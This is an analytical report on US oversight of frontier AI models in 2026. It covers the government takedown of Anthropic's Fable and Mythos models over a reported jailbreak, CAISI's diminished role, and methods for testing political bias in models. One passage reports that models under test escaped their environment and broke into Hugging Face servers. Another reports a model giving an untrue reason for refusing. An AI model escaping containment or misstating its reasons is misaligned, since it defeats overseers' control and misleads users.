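His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during the first Trump administration. That is a scientific post, so his appointment doesn't look like an attempt to install a political minder. Commerce confirmed on 20 July that Fall was resigning after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). He left without a public explanation, so his resignation can't be counted as evidence of pressure. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026).

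### The June order and the halt to publication

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days to examine a new model. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Trump rejected that draft because he feared it would stifle innovation. Former White House AI adviser David Sacks reportedly dropped his opposition once the review period fell to 30 days.

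The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' advanced hacking abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models have crossed that threshold. The order lists the officials the director must consult on that decision, and Commerce isn't among them. Commerce has only a consulting role, through NIST, in designing the process. The order therefore gave the most consequential federal AI test to agencies other than Commerce, which had been doing the testing.

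Developers may ask the government whether a model is covered, give officials early access and help choose the "trusted partners" who get it next. All of this is formally voluntary, and a separate clause states that the section does not authorise any compulsory licence or preclearance.

The benchmark is a capability test, so a model's political opinions should have no effect on its score. Secrecy is also easy to justify, because a published hacking test would let developers train for it and show attackers which skills the government feared most. But because the threshold is secret too, outsiders can't check whether officials set it before or after they saw a particular company's score. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order doesn't define a covered model or provide new money. The Brennan Center describes a politically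 motivated purge of the NSA's leadership in 2025, so the agency isn't clearly better protected from politics than CAISI.

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story, which relies on unnamed sources and names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. The reported reason was concern that criminals or hostile states could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, saying only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Commerce had already removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and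 Microsoft in May, without explanation, according to Transformer.

The halt drew objections from within the president's own Republican Party. In a letter published by his office (2026), Senator Ted Budd backed the NSA's role and the administration's security aims, but asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that CAISI's findings helped other researchers and had made American businesses aware of DeepSeek's security flaws.

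CAISI published its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, five weeks after the reported instruction. A November Associated Press report carried by ABC News said that the centre "has stopped publishing its research", which is too broad if it meant from June onwards. The July assessment also suggests that the halt didn't apply to Chinese models. Exempting them would slant the public record, but the only evidence of an exemption is this one publication, and nobody has released the text of the instruction.

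### The takedown of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for the general public with extra safeguards, in the same week as the Journal's report. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it received a directive from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. In response, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed its *Complaint* (2026) in a later lawsuit. The complaint says that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and that the government had never before used this export-control power to restrict access to an AI model.

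The directive and its effect are documented, but the finding behind it is much harder to establish. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details and officials supplied only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, which apparently consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It added that the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

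Anthropic had an interest in making the flaw sound small. A third party could check Anthropic's claim about GPT-5.5 by running both models on the same code, but the government has not published a rival account of the jailbreak.

The government's explanation came from an unnamed official. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, citing Axios, reports that the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its national security systems. On this account, the jailbreak mattered because it might give unvetted people the hacking abilities that Fable's safeguards were supposed to block, and even a narrow jailbreak could be dangerous while the government repaired its own defences.

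The warning seems to have come from Amazon. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing, and that Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little to gain from raising a baseless alarm.

Officials first restored Mythos 5 to a limited group of trusted partners. Protect Democracy notes that neither the partners' names nor the criteria for choosing them are public. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June (CBS News, *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*), and the models became available again on 1 July. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of American press coverage, reports that Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's security plans.

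The Cato Institute notes that Fable returned with tighter guardrails and handed more requests to weaker models. These changes suggest the negotiations dealt at least partly with safeguards. But nobody has published the standard that the new version met and the old one failed, so other developers cannot tell from the episode what they must do to avoid the same treatment.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

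On 26 June, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 as a limited preview for a small group of partners. It had told the government about their participation. The Center for American Progress quotes both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the government had requested the limited preview. Altman called it "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

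The request is documented because the company that received it described it publicly. The claim that OpenAI complied out of fear is an inference. Protect Democracy alleges in the complaint that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement to restrict distribution, but it makes this allegation "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they expect to support with evidence later.

### A framework that is unclassified but secret

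The executive order gave agencies 60 days to write the voluntary framework for developers. On 3 August, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the agencies had finished on time, but the official wouldn't reveal what the framework contained. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, which cites Axios, the official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The complaint says the government has shown the framework to selected AI companies.

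On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework's text, participants, legal authority and criteria for granting access to models. It sued four agencies on 1 September. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks or thresholds, so the strongest argument for secrecy, that disclosure would help attackers, doesn't apply to most of its request. Rules on how a company can appeal or who chooses trusted partners would teach an attacker little about hacking. Some details could be sensitive, such as a participant's unreleased products, but an agency can remove those and publish the rest.

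On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not released the framework. The first batch of records came a few days later. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes 132 pages with almost everything blacked out. They showed little except that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. In November, The Information reported that the administration had since refused to produce key documents, which suggests that the dispute had progressed very little.

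The framework's rules could be sensible and its partners well chosen, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking for the abuses that worry critics on both sides, such as a hidden demand about what a model may say. It also makes mistakes harder to catch, whether the review clears a dangerous model or blocks a safe one. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Researchers from two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported on 26 August that about 700 AI agents had taken part. Protect Democracy argues that specialists now working on this kind of failure can't tell whether the government's review tests for it.

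### Whom CAISI's leaders answer to

In October, The Information reported that the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage CAISI. That would have been around the time Burns was removed. A White House official said problems coordinating with Commerce had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the president's AI decisions.

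The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, a looser version of The Information's account. Its two sources were former officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The two stories probably describe the same arrangement, and if so, it concerns a few senior people, not the whole staff. The evidence consists only of press reports, but it is fairly strong for its kind because a White House official defended the plan to The Information instead of denying it.

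Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. Britain offers some support for the second view. When Transformer compared CAISI with UK AISI in July, the British institute had more influence across government, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser. Technical staff can evidently work close to a head of government and still do useful tests.

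However, Leung's two roles were public, while the American arrangement is reportedly informal, so a request to soften a finding might leave no written record. This makes the arrangement more worrying than a formal line of reporting, even if everyone involved behaves well at first.

### Security, punishment or a turf war?

Mythos's capabilities support the case for a security motive, since it could find weaknesses in the software that banks, hospitals and governments depend on. Anthropic had initially restricted it for that reason. The company also accepts in its statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, if it does so through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

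The timing also fits the government's account reasonably well. The official who spoke to Axios predicted a lockdown of a few weeks, and it lasted 18 days. Transformer reported that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access, which officials trying to destroy the company would have had little reason to do.

Critics point to the feud that preceded the directive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on military use of its models, and Burns had lost his job seven weeks before the takedown, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic. Three days after the directive, Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute told Politico that the administration's priority had become "first and foremost taking down Anthropic" (reproduced in the R Street Institute's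 *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, 2026). This was his interpretation, and he cited no inside knowledge. The quick reversal suggests that "taking down" is too strong, although officials could have wanted to punish the company without ruining it.

The closest comparison is GPT-5.6, a powerful model that the government asked OpenAI to hold back even though OpenAI had much better relations with the administration than Anthropic did. That counts against the idea that officials cared only about hurting Anthropic. OpenAI did get a request, while Anthropic got an order with a ninety-minute deadline. But if the official's account is right, Anthropic had first received a request and turned it down, so the harsher treatment may reflect that refusal more than a political grudge.

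This explanation is awkward for the government, because participation was supposed to be voluntary under the executive order issued ten days earlier. Cato concludes that a request isn't voluntary if the penalty for declining it is the loss of a product, and calls the arrangement a licensing system in disguise. It opposes drug-style approval for AI, but argues that a formal regulator would at least have to give technical reasons, follow a known procedure and hear appeals. Cato and the Center for American Progress disagree about how much regulation AI needs, so their agreement on this point carries more weight than either view alone.

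Rivalry between departments may also have contributed to the order and the publication halt. The Journal, as relayed by Gizmodo, described the order as a win for Bessent and Cairncross, and some officials complained that it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Axios reported that Bessent and Cairncross were fighting each other by mid-June, with Cairncross convinced that the Treasury had become too involved and Bessent's allies convinced that Cairncross lacked urgency. Such rivalry can sideline a technical agency even if no one wants to help or hurt a particular developer.

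The evidence of a retaliatory motive is circumstantial. No memo or message that has come to light, and no named official, gives retaliation as the reason for the June directive, and the Brennan Center notes that allies of the administration deny any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The closest thing to direct evidence is anonymous sources' account of a political reason for Burns's removal, but that decision concerned a person, not a model. A real security worry probably prompted the June action, though bad relations with Anthropic may have made officials quicker to use coercion. Transformer judged at the time that it was hard to tell safety concerns from hostility, and that still seems fair.

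### Technical staff bypassed

Published accounts of the June events describe a decision that senior officials made largely without the testers. They mention none of the signs we would expect if someone had bent a technical verdict for political ends, such as a tester's complaint, a revised score or a changed threshold. Transformer, citing Politico, reports that Cairncross, Bessent, Lutnick, an export-control official and several presidential aides were among those who weighed in when the White House first responded. Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities, but CAISI's own tests seem to have had little influence, and he held his technical meetings with Anthropic and the administration on the following Monday. The government also had no agreed threshold to apply. The Brennan Center points out that the directive came before agencies could have started the classified testing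 that the order had requested.

CAISI has had a marginal role elsewhere too. Сизов, citing CNBC, reports that it was missing from the list of federal bodies in GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the White House announced in July. Transformer noticed that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable and Mythos list vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found flaws that the companies didn't credit, or its smaller staff may have found fewer.

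Bypassing an evaluation body and telling it what to find are different problems that need different safeguards. A requirement to publish a written technical finding before restricting a model, or soon afterwards in an emergency, would have addressed the June case. The changes to CAISI's leadership are more relevant to future verdicts, because a White House that can remove a director within a week, stop publication and informally supervise senior staff could influence findings, even if it has not done so yet.

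The lack of evidence that findings were altered would also be more reassuring if CAISI published more. If its testers found before 12 June that Fable's safeguards were easy to defeat, publishing that result without the dangerous details would have helped the government defend its directive. If they found that the safeguards held up well, publishing that would have helped Anthropic challenge the directive. Commerce has released neither result, so outsiders can't tell whether the government acted on its own experts' advice or against it.

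## Can a model's political content be tested neutrally?

CAISI twice published a measure in 2025 of how often a model repeats the Chinese Communist Party's (CCP's) talking points, but its recent reports don't include it. Other public bodies and a private board have also set standards for political answers, and the standards differ so much that the same answer can pass one test and fail another.

### Grading answers against a list

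CAISI calls its measure the "CCP alignment score". Testers ask a model open questions about China, check each answer against a list of party talking points, and record the percentage of those points the answer endorses. An answer that endorsed one of five talking points would score 20%. The model's score is the average over all the questions.

CAISI's announcements don't name the people who wrote the list. NIST says only that CAISI built its private benchmarks with academic institutions and other federal agencies. The State Department is the most likely partner. In July 2025, Reuters saw a memo showing that State and Commerce officials were testing Chinese models with standard lists of questions in Chinese and English. According to The Standard's *US scrutinizes Chinese AI for ideological bias memo shows*, which carries the Reuters story, the officials scored whether a model engaged with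 each question and how closely any answer followed Beijing's line. A State Department official said they might publish the results to warn people about bias in Chinese AI. So the people who decided what counted as a party narrative probably worked for a government that was in dispute with the party and hoped the results would persuade others.

Their list may still be accurate. A claim that nobody died in the 1989 crackdown around Tiananmen Square is false whoever grades it. But one of the memo's examples of alignment with Beijing was support for China's claims to disputed islands in the South China Sea. In 2016, an international tribunal rejected China's claim to historic rights over most of that sea, but it didn't rule on who owns the islands. A grader who marks support for China's island claims "inaccurate and misleading", the phrase CAISI used about DeepSeek, takes a side in an open legal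 dispute. CAISI's announcements don't include any of the talking points, so readers can't tell how many are false and how many are contested.

The test language greatly affects the score. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in four languages and found heavy censorship only in Chinese. The model agreed with far fewer of the talking points in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. A tester who used only English would have found relatively little censorship. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found a sharper difference between languages in GLM-Z1, an earlier model from Z.ai. The model answered all 32 politically sensitive questions accurately in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen, but refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship or Hong Kong in Chinese.

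CAISI presents the score as a measure of censorship, but a model can censor without repeating talking points, and vice versa. Human reviewers for *Detection Is Cheap* read 128 Chinese-language answers from four models and found party framing in 94% of those from Alibaba's Qwen and 78% of those from DeepSeek. A test that counted only refusals would have passed Qwen, and one that counted only talking points could pass a model that refuses every question. The two-part scoring in the State Department's memo handles this better than a single percentage.

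CAISI also enlarged its set of questions and talking points between the DeepSeek and Kimi reports, and it warns readers not to compare scores across the two. On the newer set, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same in Chinese as DeepSeek's R1-0528, which CAISI called the most censored Chinese model it had tested. R1-0528 came out before DeepSeek V3.1, so CAISI's finding soon contradicted the memo's claim that each new version of the Chinese models showed more censorship.

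Researchers outside the American government have found the same slant. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far each model's answers departed from those of a comparison group, rather than from a list of right answers. DeepSeek-R1 departed clearly from the group on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, while no model did on 100 questions about sensitive American subjects. This partly answers Eric Hartford's complaint that CAISI looked for Chinese bias and not American bias. But most of the comparison models were Western, and if they all share an American bias, this method can't detect it. The paper acknowledges that a group of Eastern models might have produced a different result.

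The same study found no unusual slant in a copy of DeepSeek-R1 hosted by Amazon. CAISI ran the DeepSeek models on its own machines and still found censorship, which Ticong took as a sign that the slant is built into the weights. Different questions or hosting could explain the disagreement. Testers should therefore specify which copy of a model they used when they test its content, as they should when they test its safeguards.

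The September 2025 report had no automatic consequence for DeepSeek, but Axios reported that Representative Darin LaHood, a Republican, hoped it would build support for barring DeepSeek from government devices. CAISI then dropped the CCP score from its published work. Its assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 and GLM-5.2 in July do not include one. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not either, but it covered only hacking.

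In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the CCP, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick whether CAISI would test for propaganda again. Khanna (2026) pointed out that under President Trump's own AI Action Plan, CAISI is supposed to study Chinese models for censorship and alignment with party talking points. But the plan requires CAISI to publish the results only "as appropriate", so CAISI can stop publishing without breaking any instruction. Publication was already erratic. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but that the results were then held up for months while Commerce's leaders failed to make a decision. Members of both parties have wanted these findings, so the test doesn't obviously favour either party, though it is much less neutral between the United States and China.

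### Passing Beijing's test

China tests models for political content, among other risks, and won't let a public service launch until it passes. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, set the minimums in February 2024 in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, the first group of which concerns breaches of "core socialist values". Human reviewers must sample at least 1,000 of these questions and find at least 90% of the model's answers acceptable. The developer also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of them. Chinese developers reportedly prepare far larger question banks than the standard requires.

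A third bank contains at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system, history and culture. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample. Without this rule, a developer could pass by making its model refuse every question about China. The range of permitted speech is still narrow. When the American security firm Promptfoo put 1,156 sensitive questions to DeepSeek in January 2025, the model refused to answer about 85% of them, according to The Washington Times (2025).

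Political content also appears in Chinese tests of general ability. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) found that C-Eval, a widely used Chinese benchmark, includes multiple-choice questions from "Ideological and Moral Cultivation", a compulsory university subject that covers Marxism and Mao Zedong Thought. A model that knows the party's answers therefore scores higher for knowledge. Such questions are a legitimate test of what a model knows, because students can learn a doctrine without believing it. But it is a mistake to read the overall score as a measure of intelligence alone.

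China's published pass marks prevent one of the abuses described earlier, in which an official quietly moves the threshold after seeing a developer's results. But they don't make the test neutral, because an evaluation body can follow a predictable procedure and still enforce one party's opinions.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers language models that federal agencies buy. It requires "truth-seeking", meaning accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality". Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order includes no test questions, scoring guide or threshold. It gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of an ideological dogma but gives no example from the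 right.

The White House budget office issued the procurement guidance in December 2025. Agencies must write the two principles into contracts and get basic documents from the seller, such as its acceptable-use policy and a description of the model. The seller must also provide a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies can ask for more, including the results of the seller's own bias tests. If a seller doesn't fix a breach, the agency can end the contract and charge the seller for removing the model.

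The guidance calls for documents instead of a score, which avoids an official list of correct opinions. But each agency then has to decide what counts as a breach, and two agencies could reach opposite conclusions about the same answer. A later administration could keep almost all of the order's text, replace DEI with an example from the right, and pressure a different set of developers.

CAISI could end up doing some of this work. NIST lists an agreement for CAISI to help the General Services Administration, the government's central buyer, evaluate models during procurement. The list includes no test of an American model against the order. If CAISI ran one, a developer could lose its federal customers over a content score, even if no one called the model unsafe.

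### Matching voters to parties

In October 2025, shortly before a general election, the Dutch Data Protection Authority tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat, four chatbots that people were using for voting advice. It gave them voter profiles and compared their recommendations with those of two established Dutch voting guides. In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either Geert Wilders's far-right Freedom Party or the left-wing alliance GreenLeft–Labour. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. Some smaller parties almost never came first, even when the profile was based directly on their own positions.

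This is one of the fairer content tests, because the authority didn't have to decide which party deserved votes. If a profile repeats one party's positions, a chatbot that matches it to another party has made a mistake. The bias also drew voters on each side towards one prominent party, rather than favouring left or right as a whole. The choice of voting guides still matters, since their editors decide which issues to include and how to word them. Real voters also seldom describe their views as neatly as the profiles do.

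The authority warned voters not to use chatbots for voting advice, suggested that such advice might break the EU AI Act, and sent its findings to the European Commission. In *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on "Woke AI"*, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2025) compared this with the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". They asked why a chatbot should be more neutral than a partisan newspaper, and how anyone could measure neutrality neutrally. The comparison with newspapers is only partly convincing, because readers usually know a newspaper's politics, whereas someone who asks a chatbot which party shares their views wants a correct match. The objection about measurement is stronger against a general duty of balance than against this test.

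### Ten models, ten governments

The Oversight Board ran a larger test in March 2026. The Board is an expert body that rules on Meta's content decisions and gets its money from a trust that Meta funded. Its researchers put seven kinds of request to ten models from six developers. They asked for a protest flyer, a satirical limerick, yes-or-no opinions on whether a leader was doing a good job and whether the user should support or protest against them, and two kinds of material about violence. They made each request about leaders or institutions in ten places and repeated it five times. Five of the places actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

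According to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the models refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and limericks about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The test produced 13,524 answers. Reviewers labelled a sample and used it to build automated classifiers, which agreed with human judgments on 97% of a separate sample. All the requests were in English and came from Australia, where such criticism is legal.

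Individual models differed widely from these averages. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests, and GPT-5.2 refused about as often for both groups. Llama 4 Maverick's refusals rose from 0% to 30%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 16% to 59%. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none of the five against Xi Jinping. It sometimes gave the evidently untrue explanation that it didn't make such material about any political leader.

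The gap is too large to be a fluke of repeated sampling, but with only ten places the Board can't measure it precisely. After adjusting for the model, the place and the target, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 27. In the report's table on Taiwan, Gemini 3 Flash has a refusal rate of 25%, but according to the text it refused nothing. The researchers seem to have mislabeled some rows, because the figures match the text once the model names are swapped.

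Taiwan's results complicate the Board's interpretation. Its laws protect criticism of the government, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate, and both Claude models were far more reluctant to criticise its leaders than those of the other free countries. Censorship laws in the target country can't explain that. The models may have learned that anything connected with China is sensitive. The Board doesn't claim to know the cause, but suggests that training data, safety training and company policy could all contribute. It asked developers to disclose government requests that affect their models' answers, but had no power to penalise them. Meta's Llama was among the models with a large gap, so there is no obvious sign that the Board treated the company leniently.

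### When definitions of neutrality conflict

Tests of a model's political content use at least four ideas of neutrality. Equal treatment requires the model to respond in the same way to requests that differ only in their political side. Balance requires it to present the main views within each answer. Accuracy requires its statements to be true, whichever side they help. Abstention, which some developers prefer, requires it to give no opinion on contested questions.

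Claude Sonnet 4's reply to a question about Japan shows the difficulty. The Board asked whether the user should support the Japanese government and demanded a yes or no. Claude replied that no simple yes or no was appropriate and that the decision depended on the user's own values. That is a good answer under a standard of abstention, and it meets the standard of equal treatment if Claude replies the same way about other governments. The Board's classifiers counted it as a refusal, as they did any answer without a clear yes or no, even one that gave both sides equal space. Grok 4 Fast answered "No", which followed the instruction but took a side.

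The Board didn't treat such refusals as bias in themselves. The models declined 41% of opinion questions about each group of governments, so they did well by the standard of equal treatment. A tester who believes that a neutral model should follow the user's instructions could use the same 41% to argue that the models stifle debate.

Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. When Llama 4 Maverick gave an opinion, it never advised supporting an authority in any of the restrictive countries, and it nearly always cited human rights. But it advised supporting leaders and governments in Britain, Chile, Taiwan and the United States. An equal-treatment test would record a strong bias, while someone who thinks repression is a good reason to withhold support would call the difference fair. A tester has to decide whether the governments of China and Britain are alike in the respects that matter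 before scoring these answers.

Even the label "favourable" required judgment. The Board counted a model's advice against protesting as favourable to the government concerned, but a warning that the police may arrest protesters is not praise for the police. Of the 232 answers advising against protest in restrictive countries, 133 mentioned risk, compared with 18 of 145 for permissive countries.

Questions that sound neutral may not be neutral. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) measured alignment with the Chinese government using 30 questions phrased as neutral requests for information, and an Anthropic model graded the answers. One question asked whether Taiwan exists as a sovereign nation. A careful answer would note that Beijing says it doesn't, that Taiwan governs itself, and that the United States has no formal diplomatic relations with it. A grader could easily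 mark part of that answer as agreement with Beijing.

A refusal can likewise be a safeguard or a form of censorship. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests whether models will help with propaganda campaigns, so its testers would normally welcome a refusal. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of benign political requests but only 18% of those critical of China, although the critical claims appear in mainstream Western reporting and human rights documents. This censorship would raise DeepSeek's result on a crude safety score. Claude Opus 5 complied with more of the critical requests (83%) than the benign ones (70%). In ten of the 19 models, compliance dropped by less than ten percentage points between benign and critical requests. Comparing how each model responds to similar requests is much more informative than comparing total refusals.

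### A paired-prompt test, worked through

A paired-prompt test makes that comparison more exact because each request has two matching versions. Anthropic published one in November 2025 with 1,350 pairs from opposing political sides. Anthropic used one of its own models as the main grader, and the grading covered refusals, whether the two answers were equally helpful, and whether each acknowledged the other side. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a test by the company CTGT with 152 pairs, each with one prompt about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. Models from xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judged the answers. Using four graders reduces the influence of any one company's politics, though all four companies are American.

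Suppose a tester writes 500 requests, each in a left and a right version, such as a speech for higher taxes and a speech for lower ones. In 440 pairs, the model either answers both versions or refuses both. It refuses only the left version in 40 pairs and only the right version in 20. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, sets aside the 440 pairs because they don't show which side the model treats worse. If the model had no lean, the other 60 would split roughly 30–30. The test statistic is

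(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 400 / 60 ≈ 6.67.

A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 1% of the time (p ≈ 0.01), so the tester has good evidence that the model refuses the left versions of these prompts more often. The difference is 20 refusals in 500, or four percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly one to seven points.

The same difference in refusals can sound large or small depending on how often the model refuses both versions of a request. If it never did, its refusal rates would be 8% for the left and 4% for the right, and a critic could say that it refuses the left "twice as often". If it refused both versions in 100 pairs, the rates would be 28% and 24%, but McNemar's statistic would be 6.67 in both cases.

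The calculation can't show whether the two versions in each pair were equivalent. For example, a request for an article arguing that the 2020 American presidential election was stolen might be paired with a request for one making the same claim about 2016. The 2020 claim helped to set off an attack on the Capitol, and a developer may have trained its model to be more careful with it for that reason. Suppose reviewers find that the left version was harsher or more dangerous in ten of the 40 pairs where the model refused only that version. Removing those ten pairs from the 500 would leave a split of 30 to 20. The statistic would fall to 100/50 = 2 and p would rise to about 0.16, so the result would no longer be significant evidence of bias.

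Reviewers, including people from both political sides, should judge whether the pairs of prompts match before anyone sees the model's answers. Otherwise a tester who dislikes the result can find a few pairs to throw out.

The pairs also need to be reasonably independent. If a tester writes ten versions of one question about abortion and the model refuses the left-leaning version of all ten, the test counts one behavior ten times and overstates how certain the result is. A sample with too many prompts on one subject can create the same problem. A statistically significant result also doesn't show why the model behaves as it does. The developer may have intended the difference, or it may come from the training data or from a safety rule about something else.

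A model that refuses both sides' requests equally often could still write an eloquent speech for one side and a feeble one for the other. Testers can ask judges to compare the quality of the paired answers, but the judges' own politics may affect the result. A count of refusals is easier to check, but it covers only part of what people mean by bias.

### Should content affect a safety verdict?

Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt make a strong case for keeping governments out of judging models' political content. They note that the EU's voluntary code for AI developers lists "radicalising" and "hateful" content among possible risks, and that officials could stretch those terms to cover ordinary arguments about immigration, Gaza or gender identity. In July 2025, a Turkish court partly blocked Grok over answers it considered insulting to President Erdoğan, to Atatürk and to religious values. Mchangama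 and Calvet-Bademunt would rather have many competing models with different outlooks than one official standard of balance. In the United States, constitutional protection for a model's output might prevent some tests of political neutrality from having legal force.

Competition works less well against a slant that users can't see. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* found that developers who built products on Chinese models struggled to remove the Chinese Communist Party's guidance, so a European could receive Beijing's views from an app with a European name. The slant can also affect answers to questions unrelated to China. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* found that on politically sensitive topics in other countries, Kimi switched to Chinese government messaging in about one answer in three and DeepSeek in about one in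 four. Sarah Cook, writing for the think tank CEPA, cites a warning from Estonia's foreign intelligence service that DeepSeek hides key information about Estonia's security and inserts Chinese propaganda.

The Swedish and Estonian agencies exist to counter foreign threats, so they have a reason to look for this problem and perhaps to overstate it. CTGT's work suggests that developers can remove the censorship by training a smaller model on the original's answers, but it studied only one pair of models and has a commercial interest in the method. Still, the evidence comes from several countries and from public and private researchers using different methods. It is good enough to justify testing for covert state propaganda and telling buyers the results.

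Those results don't necessarily belong in a safety verdict. A model that helps someone build a weapon endangers people who never chose to use the model, while slanted answers mostly affect the model's own users, who can switch to another model or check a second source once they know about the slant. A school and a software company may also reasonably care about slant to different degrees, which a single "unsafe" label would hide.

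Elections are the hardest case, because bad advice to many voters can affect people who never used the chatbot. Testers can check for some problems without judging opinions, such as whether a model gives the wrong polling date or attributes one party's positions to a rival. Whether it describes a candidate too warmly is a matter of opinion, and a government facing re-election is an especially poor judge of that.

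A ban on official content tests would also stop a government from warning the public about a foreign state's propaganda. If the government could test only foreign models, it would never look for its own influence on domestic ones. The Oversight Board's test included American and Chinese models and criticism of both governments. DeepSeek-V3's answers were favourable to the Chinese authorities on all 60 of the opinion questions about them that it answered, and this result didn't depend on an American official's list of talking points.

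## What legal limits apply when a government acts against a model?

In the United States, the legal limits depend mostly on what the government does to a model or its developer. Judges scrutinise bans most closely. A threat can break the same free-speech rules, but someone has to prove that an official made it. Officials have much more freedom to stop buying a model, and if they only publish an unfavourable finding, a court may refuse to hear the case.

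The table covers a case in which officials call a model "unsafe" because of its answers about immigration. For each of the four acts, it lists the developer's best legal argument and the main obstacle to winning.

| Government act | Best argument | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Formal ban or refused licence | Censorship, or an invented reason | A second reason unrelated to opinions |
| Threat | Coercion to suppress speech | Proving the threat and its effect |
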